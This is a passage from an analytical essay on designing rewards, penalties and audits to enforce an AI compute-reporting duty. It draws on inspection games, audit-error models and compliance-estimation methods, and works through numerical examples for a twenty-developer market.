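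All these calculations assume that the violator's advantage is the same at every compliance rate. *Games under Institutional Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) drops this assumption and extends the work to the collective-risk game, which researchers often use to model climate change. Each member of a group can give up a fixed fraction of its endowment. If too few members contribute, each member faces a given risk of losing what it has left. A member whose contribution would decide the outcome gains by contributing whenever that risk exceeds the fraction it gives up. At some compliance rates, the temptation to violate may therefore disappear without any rewards or penalties.

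In simulations with twenty parties and strong selection, the total cost of rewards, penalties and the hybrid rose, fell and rose again as the incentive grew, as before, and the pattern was more pronounced at higher risk. The extension still uses the cheaper tool at each headcount, so it adds no evidence about abrupt switching. Its formulas for strong selection also replace the changing temptation with its average, which removes the feature that sets the collective-risk game apart.

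### Harm that the spending figures leave out

A scheme that minimises spending may leave violations in place for longer than a more expensive one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure social welfare, defined as the population's total earnings minus the authority's spending. In the public goods game, each complier adds c(r − 1) to welfare. A reward with a leverage of 1 has no further effect on welfare, because the recipient gains what the authority spends. A penalty reduces welfare by both the authority's spending and the violator's loss. The incentive that maximises welfare often differs from the one that minimises spending.

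This way of counting suits a suspended licence better than a fine. Somebody receives the money from a fine, but the model counts it as destroyed, which makes fines look worse than they are. The welfare total also covers only the steps in which some parties comply and others do not, so it omits the later benefits of reaching full compliance quickly. It includes only the players' welfare, so it also omits any harm that an unreported training run does to the public.

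### The inspection game

In the spending models, the authority can see who complied, but in the inspection game it has to pay for an audit to find out. A developer decides whether to violate, which gains it D, and the authority decides whether to audit, which costs it k. An audit always reveals whether the developer violated. If the authority catches a violation, it gains B, which is more than k, and the developer pays a penalty F, which is more than D.

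Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the authority always audited, nobody would violate and the audits would be a waste of money. If it never audited, everybody would violate and audits would become worthwhile. In equilibrium both choose at random, at rates that leave the other side indifferent. Let v be the violation rate and p the audit probability:

Authority's gain from an audit: vB − k = 0, so v = k/B

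Developer's gain from a violation: D − pF = 0, so p = D/F

With k = 1 and B = 10, the violation rate is 10%. An audit has a one in ten chance of finding a violation, which is worth 10, so its expected benefit equals its cost of 1. If D is 0.6 and the penalty is 2.4, the authority audits 25% of developers.

The penalty does not appear in the formula for violations. If the authority doubles it to 4.8, violating becomes unattractive at the old audit rate, so violations fall at first. Audits then catch too little to pay for themselves, the authority cuts them back, and violations return to 10%. For twenty developers the yearly averages are:

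| Penalty F | Audits | Violations | Violations caught | Violations that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

A larger penalty therefore saves money on audits but prevents no violations. If most of the harm comes from training runs that the authority never learns about, a larger penalty makes things worse. To reduce violations, the authority has to make audits cheaper or gain more from each violation it catches. For example, halving k halves the violation rate to 5%.

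The paradox depends on B, the authority's gain, staying the same when the penalty rises. If the authority keeps the fines and counts them as part of that gain, raising the penalty from 2.4 to 4.8 raises B from 10 to 12.4, and the violation rate falls to about 8%. If the authority hands the fines to the treasury, raising the penalty doesn't reduce violations in this way.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the inspection game to the political scientist Tsebelis, who used it to show that it is a mistake to treat an opponent's behaviour as a fixed risk. In the paper's own version, citizens and inspectors copy more successful peers. Crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium if populations are infinite, but in finite populations chance eventually pushes the cycle to an extreme where one behaviour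 disappears. Large penalties make crime more likely to be the one that disappears, so they do deter crime in this setting. Penalties only slightly above the gain from crime also work well, and intermediate ones work worst.

This is little help to a regulator with a single inspection team. When there are far fewer inspectors than citizens, the size of the penalty no longer affects the outcome, which depends on whether the crime rate starts above or below k/B. If it starts above, inspecting is worthwhile, so all the inspectors do it and crime dies out. If it starts below, they all stop inspecting and every citizen ends up committing crime. With k/B at 10%, an industry that began with 5% violators would end with only violators. The result is this extreme because inspectors in the model only copy one another, so once all of them have stopped, none starts again. A real agency would presumably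 notice the rise in violations and resume inspecting.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to training language models, with one model answering questions and another auditing the answers. They subtract e from the auditor's payoff whenever it audits a good answer, which raises the violation rate to (k + e)/(B + e). With k = 1, B = 10 and e = 1, the rate rises from 10% to 18%. Because the equilibrium is unstable, they use a controller to keep adjusting both models' rewards during training, more often than a regulator can rewrite its penalties. This reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%.

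### Committing to an audit rate

The authority can escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. If the penalty is 2.4 and the authority commits to auditing 26% of developers, a violation gains a developer 0.6 but carries an expected penalty of 0.624, so all twenty comply. Doubling the penalty to 4.8 lets the authority achieve the same result with an audit rate of 13%. Violations no longer rise to cancel this benefit, because the authority has committed not to cut audits further.

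That freedom is tempting because committing to an audit rate costs the authority money. At 26%, it pays for about 5.2 audits a year and catches nobody. Without the commitment, it would pay for five audits a year and catch an average of half a violation, worth 5, so its audits would cover their costs while two violations a year continued. Commitment is therefore worthwhile only if preventing a violation is worth more than 2.6 to the authority. If a legislature judged an agency by its catches, the agency would have a reason to refuse to commit, because it would look least productive when deterrence was working best. A statutory minimum number of audits or a public random draw could make the commitment harder to break.

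A commitment to inspect also has to last as long as the duty it enforces. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector can commit to its random strategy ("inspector leadership"), the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. If an authority had six audits a year and completed the sixth in September, developers would be free to violate until January. The authority could avoid this by making a separate random draw each month and never announcing a yearly total.

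Audit capacity is also limited, so auditing one developer takes time that could have gone to auditing another. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies an inspector who can commit but can check at most one of two parties in each period. If D is 0.6 and the penalty is 1, deterring each party requires an audit rate of at least 60%. Deterring both at constant rates would therefore require at least 1.2 inspections per period, but the inspector can make only one.

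### Auditing on a small budget

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how an authority should divide audits among different kinds of report when it commits to its audit policy in advance. Their main examples are benefit and loan applications. Each applicant reports a type, which may differ from their true type, and the authority pays according to the report. An applicant who is audited and found to have misreported pays a penalty. If several equilibria are possible, the authority plans for the worst one.

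In their smallest example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who falsely claims the higher payment gains 1 but loses 4 if an audit exposes the claim. The critical audit rate for high claims is therefore 25%, the same ratio of gain to penalty as in the inspection game. At or below that rate, the authority has to plan for everyone claiming 2. Just above it, everyone tells the truth, and the authority's payoff per applicant jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.88, even after paying 1 for each audit. The authority never needs to audit low claims, since nobody gains by making a false one.

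With more types, applicants divide at a cut-off. Applicants report truthfully if they are entitled to more than the best available lie would earn them, and the rest make whichever false claim pays best. The authority should therefore audit the more profitable claims more often. A higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off, because it can respond to a higher penalty by auditing less without changing anyone's behaviour. If each audit has a price but the number of audits is unlimited, the best policy sometimes tolerates false claims, because when nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment, checking the honest claims can cost more than paying the few false ones.

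A hard limit on the number of audits can make lying profitable when many applicants lie at once. Suppose twenty applicants face the payments in the small example. If they are honest, ten claim the higher payment, and auditing a quarter of those claims takes 2.5 audits on average. But if all twenty claim it, 2.5 audits cover only one claim in eight, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues show that with five audits or fewer, no audit policy can rule out everyone claiming the higher payment. With more than five, the authority can promise to concentrate its audits on those claims whenever there are suspiciously many, and because of that promise it seldom has to. It therefore needs about twice the capacity it normally uses.

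An authority that cannot afford this capacity gains little from a small budget increase, because extra audits below the critical number bring in penalties but do not make anyone report honestly. It would gain more by doubling the penalty to 8, which halves the critical number to 2.5, or by applying the duty to fewer parties. Under a compute reporting duty, parties profit from reporting a low figure or not reporting at all, so a small authority would have to aim its audits at low and missing reports.

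An authority that starts with rewards must still pay for audits, because a reward gives violators a reason to claim that they complied. Suppose that the authority offers 0.7 for a complete report, that reporting has a net cost of 0.6 to the developer before any reward, and that a developer caught filing a false report loses only the reward. An honest developer then gains 0.1, and a dishonest one gains 0.7 unless an audit exposes it. Honest reporting is more profitable only if the authority audits more than 86% of claims, which means at least eighteen audits if all twenty developers claim. If a false claim also carries a penalty of 2.1, auditing 22% is enough. The authority could instead pay a larger reward, say 2.5, only to developers that pass an audit. Auditing a quarter of them would then give each honest developer an expected reward of 0.625, just above the net cost of reporting.

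All these audit rates assume that audits are always accurate. Das and colleagues leave noisy checks as an open problem. Their model also assumes so many applicants that no single report changes the overall pattern. With only twenty developers, one developer's report could change how many claims look suspicious, and so how many audits its rivals face.

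## How audit errors change the effect of rewards and penalties

In the inspection game, a penalty of 2.4 and an audit rate just above 25% outweigh a violator's advantage of 0.6 if the auditor never makes a mistake. If the auditor condemns one in ten compliers and clears three in ten violators, the same penalty needs an audit rate of about 42%. Errors also change whether rewards or penalties cost less, and which parties choose to take part.

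### The compliance condition

Suppose that complying costs a party e, that the authority audits it with probability p, and that a verdict of violation brings a penalty of s. A complier suffers the penalty after a false alarm, which has probability f. A violator escapes it after a missed violation, which has probability m. The party's expected costs are:

Complying: e + pfs

Violating: p(1 − m)s

The party complies if the first is no larger than the second:

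e ≤ ps(1 − f − m)

If the authority instead pays a reward of the same size to each audited party that it judges to have complied, a complier expects to gain p(1 − f)s − e and a violator expects to gain pms, so the condition for complying is the same. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive both versions and let e differ between parties. Each party complies if its own cost is below the limit, so fewer parties comply when the incentive is weaker. In the public goods game, every party has the same cost, D.

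Only the sum of the two error rates appears in the condition, so both kinds of mistake weaken the incentive equally. With an audit rate of 25% and a penalty of 2.4, the expected penalties are:

| Error rates | For a complier | For a violator | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| f = 0.2, m = 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| f = 0, m = 0.2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| f = 0.1, m = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

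The authority has to raise the penalty to 4 or the audit rate to 42% to bring the incentive in the last row back to 0.6. If f and m add up to 1, as they do when the auditor decides by tossing a coin, no penalty is large enough.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest credit the equal-harm result for penalties to Ivan Png's *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Rizzolli and Stanca point out in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012) that this result implies that, if only deterrence matters, a judge should be indifferent between convicting one more innocent person and acquitting one more guilty one.

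An authority can trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence it demands before it finds a violation. Suppose requiring a second, independent record lowers f from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises m from 0.1 to 0.3. Then f + m rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the stricter standard protects compliers but weakens the incentive to comply. Better audit technology can reduce both errors.

Some false alarms do not weaken the incentive to comply. Rizzolli and Stanca report an objection by the economist Henrik Lando, who distinguishes mistakes about what happened from mistakes about who did it. Suppose an authority finds traces of an unreported training run in a shared data centre and blames the wrong tenant. The tenant faced that risk whether or not it reported its own runs. If the authority can also penalise it for its own violations, the risk adds the same amount to its expected penalty whether it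 complies or not, so it does not affect the tenant's choice.

The equal-harm result also assumes that a party either complies or doesn't. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) contrasts this with models in which people choose how much care to take, such as how slowly to drive. If a court might set the speed limit too low, a driver can reduce the risk of liability by driving more slowly than is best for society, so errors may produce too much care. Other scholars reply that this won't happen if people pay only for the harm that the required care would have prevented. Suppose the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet but courts wrongly demand eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence is then liable only for harm from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, and paying for that harm is cheaper than raising the fence.

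A fixed fine for an incomplete report doesn't protect a developer in this way, because the fine is the same however little the missing information mattered. A developer that fears a false alarm might therefore send far more information than the authority needs, including details of runs that the duty doesn't cover.

### How errors move the switch point

*Liability for Harm or Restitution for Benefit?* (Wittman, 1984) is the source of the majority rule that law and economics uses to choose between rewards and penalties. If a reward and a penalty cost the same to apply, rewards are cheaper while fewer than half of the parties comply, and penalties are cheaper once more than half do. The reasoning is the same as Oliver's.

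Once audits contain errors, the number of rewards and penalties depends on verdicts instead of behaviour. If x is the compliance rate, the share of audits that lead to each is:

Rewards: (1 − f)x + m(1 − x)

Penalties: fx + (1 − m)(1 − x)

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest use these shares to give a general condition for when rewards cost less. They don't solve it for the switch point, but that takes only a little arithmetic. Every audit ends in one verdict or the other, so with equal unit costs the two tools cost the same when half of the audits end in a verdict of compliance. Solving for x gives:

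x = 1/2 − (m − f)/[2(1 − f − m)]

If the auditor misses violations at the same rate as it raises false alarms, the switch point stays at 50%, because the number of violators it clears then equals the number of compliers it wrongly flags. If the rate of missed violations is higher, the switch point falls, because the rewards that go to violators make rewards the more expensive tool at a lower compliance rate.

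When penalties have one and a half times the leverage of rewards, the costs are equal when 40% of verdicts are favourable, and the switch point is (0.4 − m)/(1 − f − m). Equal error rates no longer cancel out:

| Error rates | Switch point, equal leverage | Switch point, penalties with 1.5 times the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50% | 40% |
| f = 0.2, m = 0.2 | 50% | 33% |
| f = 0.1, m = 0.3 | 33% | 17% |
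| f = 0.3, m = 0.1 | 67% | 50% |

The same switch points apply to Chen and colleagues' fixed budget when groups are large, because the authority then divides its money among the parties it judges to be compliers or violators. In small groups, chance matters more and the switch points differ.

Missed violations are probably the more common error under a reporting duty, because finding a hidden training run is harder than confirming a reported one. That would favour switching early from rewards to penalties. The formula assumes that the authority knows the compliance rate, but the authority may have to estimate it from the same faulty audits.

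Errors also increase the bill, both because the incentive has to be larger and because some of it goes to the wrong parties. Suppose that the authority audits all twenty developers and wants an incentive of 0.7. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, each reward or penalty has to be 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. The totals, with equal leverage, are:

| Developers that comply | Rewards, no errors | Penalties, no errors | Rewards, with errors | Penalties, with errors |
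|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 0 | 21.0 | 2.3 |

With three compliers, rewards cost more than four times as much as they would if audits were accurate, and about two thirds of the money goes to violators. Rewards still cost less than penalties, but the difference is much smaller than it would be with accurate audits. With eighteen compliers, more than half of all penalties fall on developers that complied, because so many developers comply. At full compliance, accurate audits would make penalties cost nothing, but audit errors mean that some compliers are still penalized.

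Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest conclude that poorer information makes rewards more attractive relative to penalties when nearly everyone complies. But rewards may still cost more than penalties. If everyone complies and both error rates are 20%, rewards are cheaper only if a unit of reward costs less than a quarter as much to apply as a unit of penalty.

### Errors that suit the authority

An authority that keeps the fines it collects has a stronger reason to go on auditing, which lowers the violation rate in the inspection game. It also has a reason to declare violations that never happened. Rewards create a similar temptation, because the authority saves money by deciding that a party that complied does not deserve one. Both temptations raise f. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest attribute them to the authority acting last, after the party has incurred the cost of complying.

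One remedy is to pass violators' fines on to those who comply, so that the authority gains nothing from either verdict. Among competing AI developers, this might create a different problem, because each would profit if a rival were wrongly fined.

The authority could instead pay every developer that files a report and take the money back from those that fail an audit. The compliance condition stays the same, but the authority now saves money by carrying out the audits it promised, which would help with the commitment problem in the inspection game. However, paying in advance is expensive because developers that nobody audits keep the payment. With a reward of 4, an audit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, paying all twenty compliers in advance costs about 78 after recoveries, compared with 18 for paying only those that pass an audit.

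### When parties can stay out

Both errors weaken the incentive equally but have different effects on who takes part. Png was the first to study errors in a model where people choose both whether to take part and whether to comply, and he found that errors discourage participation. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) also linked mistaken sanctions to people avoiding socially desirable activities.

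*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows that a larger penalty can then reduce the number of parties that comply. In its main example, the authority audits everyone and reaches the right verdict 75% of the time, so f and m are both 0.25. The cost of complying is spread evenly across parties from 0 to 1. High-benefit parties gain 1.5 from taking part, low-benefit parties gain 0.5, and a party that stays out gets nothing.

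With a penalty of 1, a complier expects to lose 0.25 through false alarms and a violator expects to lose 0.75. All the high-benefit parties take part, because even those that violate gain 0.75 overall. The half with compliance costs below 0.5 comply. No low-benefit party takes part and violates, because it would lose 0.25 overall. A low-benefit party that complies gains 0.25 minus its compliance cost, so only the quarter with costs below 0.25 take part.

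The authority now doubles the penalty to 2. High-benefit parties lose 1 more by violating than by complying, before counting the compliance cost, so they all comply. But compliers now lose 0.5 on average to false alarms, which is all that a low-benefit party gains from taking part. All the low-benefit parties therefore leave, including those that had complied.

If h is the share of high-benefit parties, the share of the whole population that complies changes from h/2 + (1 − h)/4, or (1 + h)/4, to h. It falls if h is below one third. The table shows the outcomes for 100 parties, 20 of them high-benefit, and adds a policy that replaces the original penalty with a reward of the same size:

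| Policy | Compliers | Violators | Stay out | Compliance rate among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |
| Penalty of 2 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| Reward of 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

The reward does not change the high-benefit parties' behaviour, but it leads all 60 low-benefit parties to take part. Of these, 20 comply and 40 violate. A low-benefit violator now gains 0.5 from taking part and an average of 0.25 from rewards it receives by mistake, and it faces no penalty. If audits were accurate, a reward of 1 would cover every party's compliance cost and all 100 would comply.

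"Higher compliance" can therefore mean a higher compliance rate among participants or a larger number of compliers. Doubling the penalty raises the rate from 75% to 100% but reduces the number of compliers by a third, while the reward lowers the rate and raises the number. An authority that wants as many reports as possible might prefer the reward. One that fears hidden training runs might prefer the larger penalty, provided that the parties that stay out actually stop training.

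Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that a small increase in the penalty reduces the number of compliers when h is below (1 − q)/q, where q is the accuracy of audits. This limit is one third at 75% accuracy and one ninth at 90%. Repeating their calculation with separate rates for false alarms (f) and missed violations (m) gives a limit of f/(1 − m). The limit is one seventh when f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, but one third when the rates are reversed. Without false alarms, a larger penalty never causes a complier to leave. So under penalties, a false alarm reduces participation more than a missed violation does, although both weaken the incentive to comply equally. Under rewards, missed violations become the bigger concern, because violators who go undetected receive the reward, which encourages them to join.

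A larger penalty can even lower the compliance rate. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show this with a second example, again with 75% accuracy. High-benefit parties gain 1 from taking part, low-benefit parties gain 0.125, and the authority also pays a reward of 0.25. If h is below one ninth, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 reduces both the number of compliers and their share of participants. Larger rewards can also lower the compliance rate by attracting too many violators.

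Sasaki and colleagues found that penalties work on a much smaller budget when participants are free to leave, because violators leave and compliers return. This result depends on penalties falling on violators. False alarms penalize compliers too, which drives them out and gives them less reason to return.

About a fifth of workers eligible for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers in the United States, don't claim it, and improper payments have made up between 20% and 30% of the total since 2003, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov. They also cite tax agency data showing that the agency penalised recipients improperly 40% of the time in 2011. This seems to be the share of penalties that were mistaken, not the chance that an honest claimant was penalised. Congress increased both the credit and the penalties for false claims over several decades. Dari-Mattiacci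 and Raskolnikov don't suggest that Congress was following their logic, and they note that nobody can count compliers precisely enough to test it.

### What the switch does to participation

Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov show that raising the penalty and cutting the reward by the same amount has the same effect as a tax on taking part. A reward-then-penalty scheme makes this change all at once. If p is the probability of an audit, replacing a reward of s with a penalty of s lowers every participant's expected payoff by ps, whether or not it complies, so the incentive to comply stays the same.

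Audit errors make this fall larger. Suppose that complying costs each developer 0.6 and that f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, so the authority needs a reward of 4 at an audit rate of 25%. Leaving aside what they gain from taking part, developers expect the following:

| | Accurate audits: complier | Accurate audits: violator | With errors: complier | With errors: violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
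| After the switch | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Complying and violating pay the same here because the incentive exactly offsets the cost of complying. A slightly larger incentive would make complying pay more. Switching from rewards to penalties lowers each developer's payoff by 0.6 with accurate audits and by 1 with errors. With errors, the authority has to offer a larger reward, part of which is profit for the developers, and later threaten a larger penalty, part of which falls on compliers. The switch could therefore drive out developers that joined only because the rewards were generous.

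An authority can soften this by phasing rewards out. The incentive to comply depends on the sum of the reward and the penalty, while participation depends on how that sum is divided between them. An authority could keep the total at 4 and move from a reward of 4 to a reward of 2 with a penalty of 2, and later to a penalty of 4 alone. In Duong and colleagues' spending model, an abrupt switch saves little compared with a gradual one near the switch point, so phasing rewards out may add little cost.

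Png suggested offsetting mistaken penalties with a payment to everyone in the activity, careful or not. His example was a payment to all drivers involved in accidents, which Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov consider unrealistic. A non-cash benefit could serve the same purpose. In 2008 the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs became regulated banks, which gave them access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov treat that access as an unintended reward for entering a regulated activity. An AI authority might similarly offer registered developers access to public computing facilities.

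This matters more for compute reporting if many developers resemble the low-benefit parties. The largest developers presumably gain far more from training than they would lose through occasional mistaken fines, so a larger penalty should make them comply more. A smaller developer may find it easier to avoid the reporting duty by training abroad or keeping its runs just below the reporting threshold.

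Developers may also differ in how accurate they expect the audits to be. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov find the same effects when all parties gain equally from taking part but disagree about the error rates. A new authority has no record showing how accurate its audits are, so a developer that expects many false alarms might leave even if the audits are accurate. However, the Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov model doesn't allow for parties taking part less or making violations harder to detect, and developers could do both.

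### Parties that dislike risk

The compliance condition treats a 25% chance of losing 4 as equivalent to losing 1 for certain, but a risk-averse party would prefer the certain loss. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that risk aversion breaks the equivalence between rewards and penalties even when audits are accurate. Under penalties, only violators face risk. Under rewards, only compliers do, because they pay the cost of complying for certain but receive the reward only if they are audited.

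Risk aversion can make the necessary reward much larger than the necessary penalty. If complying costs 0.6 and accurate audits cover 25% of parties, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's equations give 2.4 for both when a party is indifferent to risk. For a party that would pay about 0.2 to avoid an even bet on winning or losing 1, and whose dislike of risk doesn't change with its wealth, the necessary penalty is about 1.8 and the necessary reward is about 4.8. If the party is much more risk-averse, no reward is large enough at that audit rate. Paying for every report and reclaiming the money after a failed audit would avoid this problem, because the violator would then bear the risk.

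Rizzolli and Stanca show that the two errors are also no longer equally harmful under risk aversion, because false alarms weaken deterrence more than missed violations do. A violator has already gained something from the violation, so a penalty of the same size would matter less to it than to a complier penalized by mistake. For the party in the example, which gains 0.6 from violating, a false alarm weakens deterrence about 27% more than a missed violation does. The difference is smaller when the gain is smaller.

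Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, works in the same direction. So does resentment at being punished despite obeying the law, which Rizzolli and Stanca list as a separate possibility and later tested in the laboratory. These effects may not matter much for a large developer whose owners can spread their risks. They could matter more for a small company that one mistaken fine might ruin, and for the employees who sign its reports.

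### Duties that are hard to specify

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest give an example in which, unlike in the cases so far, the authority doesn't know who should comply. Compliance is worth $100 to society and costs one person $90 and another $110, so only the first should comply. With a penalty of $91, the first complies and the second pays the penalty, even though the second person's compliance would cost more than it is worth. With a reward of $91, the first complies and the second goes without the reward.

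De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, argue that legal systems reward people for composing songs or saving cargo from a sinking ship because no lawmaker knows who can write good music or which part of the cargo is worth saving. They argue for penalties in simple settings, where everyone has similar costs and the lawmaker knows them, because a large enough penalty makes everyone comply and the lawmaker doesn't have to impose it.

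Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest see a second case for rewards where a duty demands much more from some people than from others, as when only some families must give up land for a motorway. A penalty leaves those families poorer even if the authority adjusts it to each one. Suppose two people have compliance costs of $80 and $90. Threatening them with penalties of $81 and $91 makes both comply, but they end up $80 and $90 worse off, just as they would under a single penalty of $100. Individual rewards of $81 and $91 would cover each person's cost. If Ding is right that disclosure burdens the leading laboratories most, the same argument may apply to compute reports.

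A compute reporting duty is simple in one respect, because the authority wants a figure from every developer with a large enough training run and would not prefer to excuse any of them. But if the rules don't make clear which computation counts, an auditor could reject a developer's honest calculation. This false alarm would be caused by the rule rather than the audit, and clearer instructions would reduce such errors at less cost than permanent rewards.

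Rewards have another advantage when the authority can't check a report without the developer's help. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that a complier that wants a reward has a reason to invite an audit and open its records, while a violator that fears a penalty has a reason to avoid one. During a reward phase, the authority could use the audits that compliers invite to learn what accurate records look like and where its rules are unclear. This is a reason to pay first even if few developers need persuading. It also suggests switching to penalties when false alarms are low enough, rather than when compliance reaches 50%, because the authority may still be making too many false alarms at that point or may have corrected its rules long before then.

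## Acting on a noisy record of compliance

An authority that plans to switch from rewards to penalties has to know when compliance has reached the switch point. Its main evidence is usually its own audit verdicts, and errors in those verdicts can make its count of compliers wrong.

### From verdicts to a compliance rate

Suppose that the authority audits a random sample of parties. A complier passes with probability 1 − f and a violator with probability m, so the share of audits that end in a pass is:

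y = x(1 − f) + (1 − x)m

Solving for x turns this observed rate back into the true one:

x = (y − m)/(1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when the test is equally likely to be positive for the sick and the healthy. In an audit, that happens when f and m add up to 1, and then no penalty is large enough to deter violations.

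With f = 0.05 and m = 0.3, the observed rate is 0.3 + 0.65x. It is 30% when nobody complies, 56% when 40% do and 95% when everybody does.

Official records can be much further from the truth, because agencies tend to list a party as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that only 3% of the pollution sources recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually complied. If an authority with the same error rates audited a quarter of the parties and listed the rest as compliant, its records would show 82.5% compliance when nobody complied. A scheme that switched from rewards to penalties at 50% compliance would then use penalties from the first day.

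The compliance rate also depends on what the authority counts. Heyes reports an early White House study in which 65% of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but only 11% of the time, so compliance was 35% by source and 89% by time. An AI authority would face a similar choice between counting developers and training runs.

### Penalties that start too early

The following calculation uses Chen and colleagues' equations to find how a miscount affects the switching policy. It is new, not a published result. It uses the standard case (groups of five, r = 2, c = 1 and equal leverage, so D = 0.6) with a per-head budget of 0.35. The authority's only error is in the headcount, and it still rewards and penalizes the right parties. This could happen if it estimated compliance from quick audits but investigated properly before paying or fining anyone.

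At this budget, rewards outweigh D as long as fewer than 57.5% comply, and penalties outweigh it once more than 42.5% do. An authority that counted correctly and switched from rewards to penalties at 50% compliance would reach full compliance. With f = 0.05 and m = 0.3, however, it observes 50% when only 31% comply. It then switches to penalties, which average about 0.50 per violator, less than the 0.6 gained by violating. Compliance falls, the observed rate drops below 50%, and the rewards resume. A population that starts with few compliers therefore settles at about 31% compliance, although the budget is large enough for full compliance.

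The remedy is to switch at an observed rate of 62.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of 50%. The authority doesn't have to hit this figure exactly, and a larger budget leaves it more room:

| Per-head budget d | True rates at which both tools work | Observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 0.35 | 42–58% | 58–67% |
| 0.40 | 34–66% | 52–73% |
| 0.50 | 17–83% | 41–84% |

Any switch point inside the range leads to full compliance. With a budget above about 0.42, the range includes an observed rate of 50%, so the authority could skip the correction. Raising the budget by a fifth, from 0.35 to about 0.42, would protect against this particular miscount.

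If the same faulty verdicts also decide who receives the rewards and penalties, the earlier formula for the switch point under audit errors applies. For these error rates, the authority should switch when true compliance reaches 31%, which it observes as 50%, so it should not correct the observed rate. But misdirecting rewards and penalties weakens the incentive to comply, and full compliance now requires a budget of about 0.48. With a budget of 0.35, compliance that starts low stalls at about 4%, well below the switch point.

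### Uncertain error rates

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy. Here, those are estimates of the authority's error rates. If the authority believes it misses 30% of violations but really misses 45%, then when it observes 62.5% compliance, the true rate is 35%, and it starts penalties too early despite the correction.

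Error rates can also differ between easy and hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the correction to human reviews of alarms from industrial vibration sensors. In a blind test, the reviewers' false-positive rate was 58% on the hardest recordings, while the estimate for easily recognisable ones is 5% to 10%. The study therefore corrects each group of recordings separately, using a range of error rates instead of a single figure. A compute authority might likewise separate runs in commercial data centres, where a landlord has records, from runs on a developer's own hardware.

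Switching from rewards to penalties may itself change the error rates. In Heyes's model, firms can spend money to make violations harder to find, for example by adding clean but useless areas to a plant for inspectors to visit. More frequent inspections encourage such spending, while more thorough ones discourage it, and heavier penalties can make pollution worse. If an authority measured m while it was paying rewards, violators could therefore hide better once penalties begin. The authority's count would then overstate compliance just as compliance started to fall.

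In *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the authority knows the compliance rate exactly, but the parties misread how much others earn before deciding whether to copy them. These errors can reduce the total cost of incentives. In one set of the paper's parameters, compliers underestimate violators' earnings by half and violators underestimate compliers' earnings by 10%. By the paper's equation, the incentive needed to get compliance started then rises from 1 to about 1.12, while the incentive needed to keep nearly everyone complying falls from 1 to about 0.65, because violation looks less profitable than it is. However, a regulator can hardly rely on firms to underestimate the profits of cheating.

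### Twenty parties and two switch points

With only twenty developers, chance adds to the error. Suppose that ten comply and the authority audits all twenty once, with f = 0.05 and m = 0.3. On average 12.5 pass, with a standard deviation of 1.6. After the correction, the estimated compliance rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the margin of 7.5 points on either side of 50% at a budget of 0.35. If the authority can conduct only six audits, the standard deviation is about 29 points.

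An authority that starts penalties when thirteen or more developers pass, the smallest whole number above 62.5%, would often start them at the wrong time. If only eight developers comply, there is a 22% chance that thirteen or more pass. If ten comply, the chance is 49%, so the authority would switch between rewards and penalties about every second year even if no developer changed its behaviour.

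Two separate switch points reduce this. The authority could start penalties when fifteen or more pass, return to rewards only when ten or fewer do, and keep its current tool in between. With ten compliers, the chance of a change in any year falls to about 10%.
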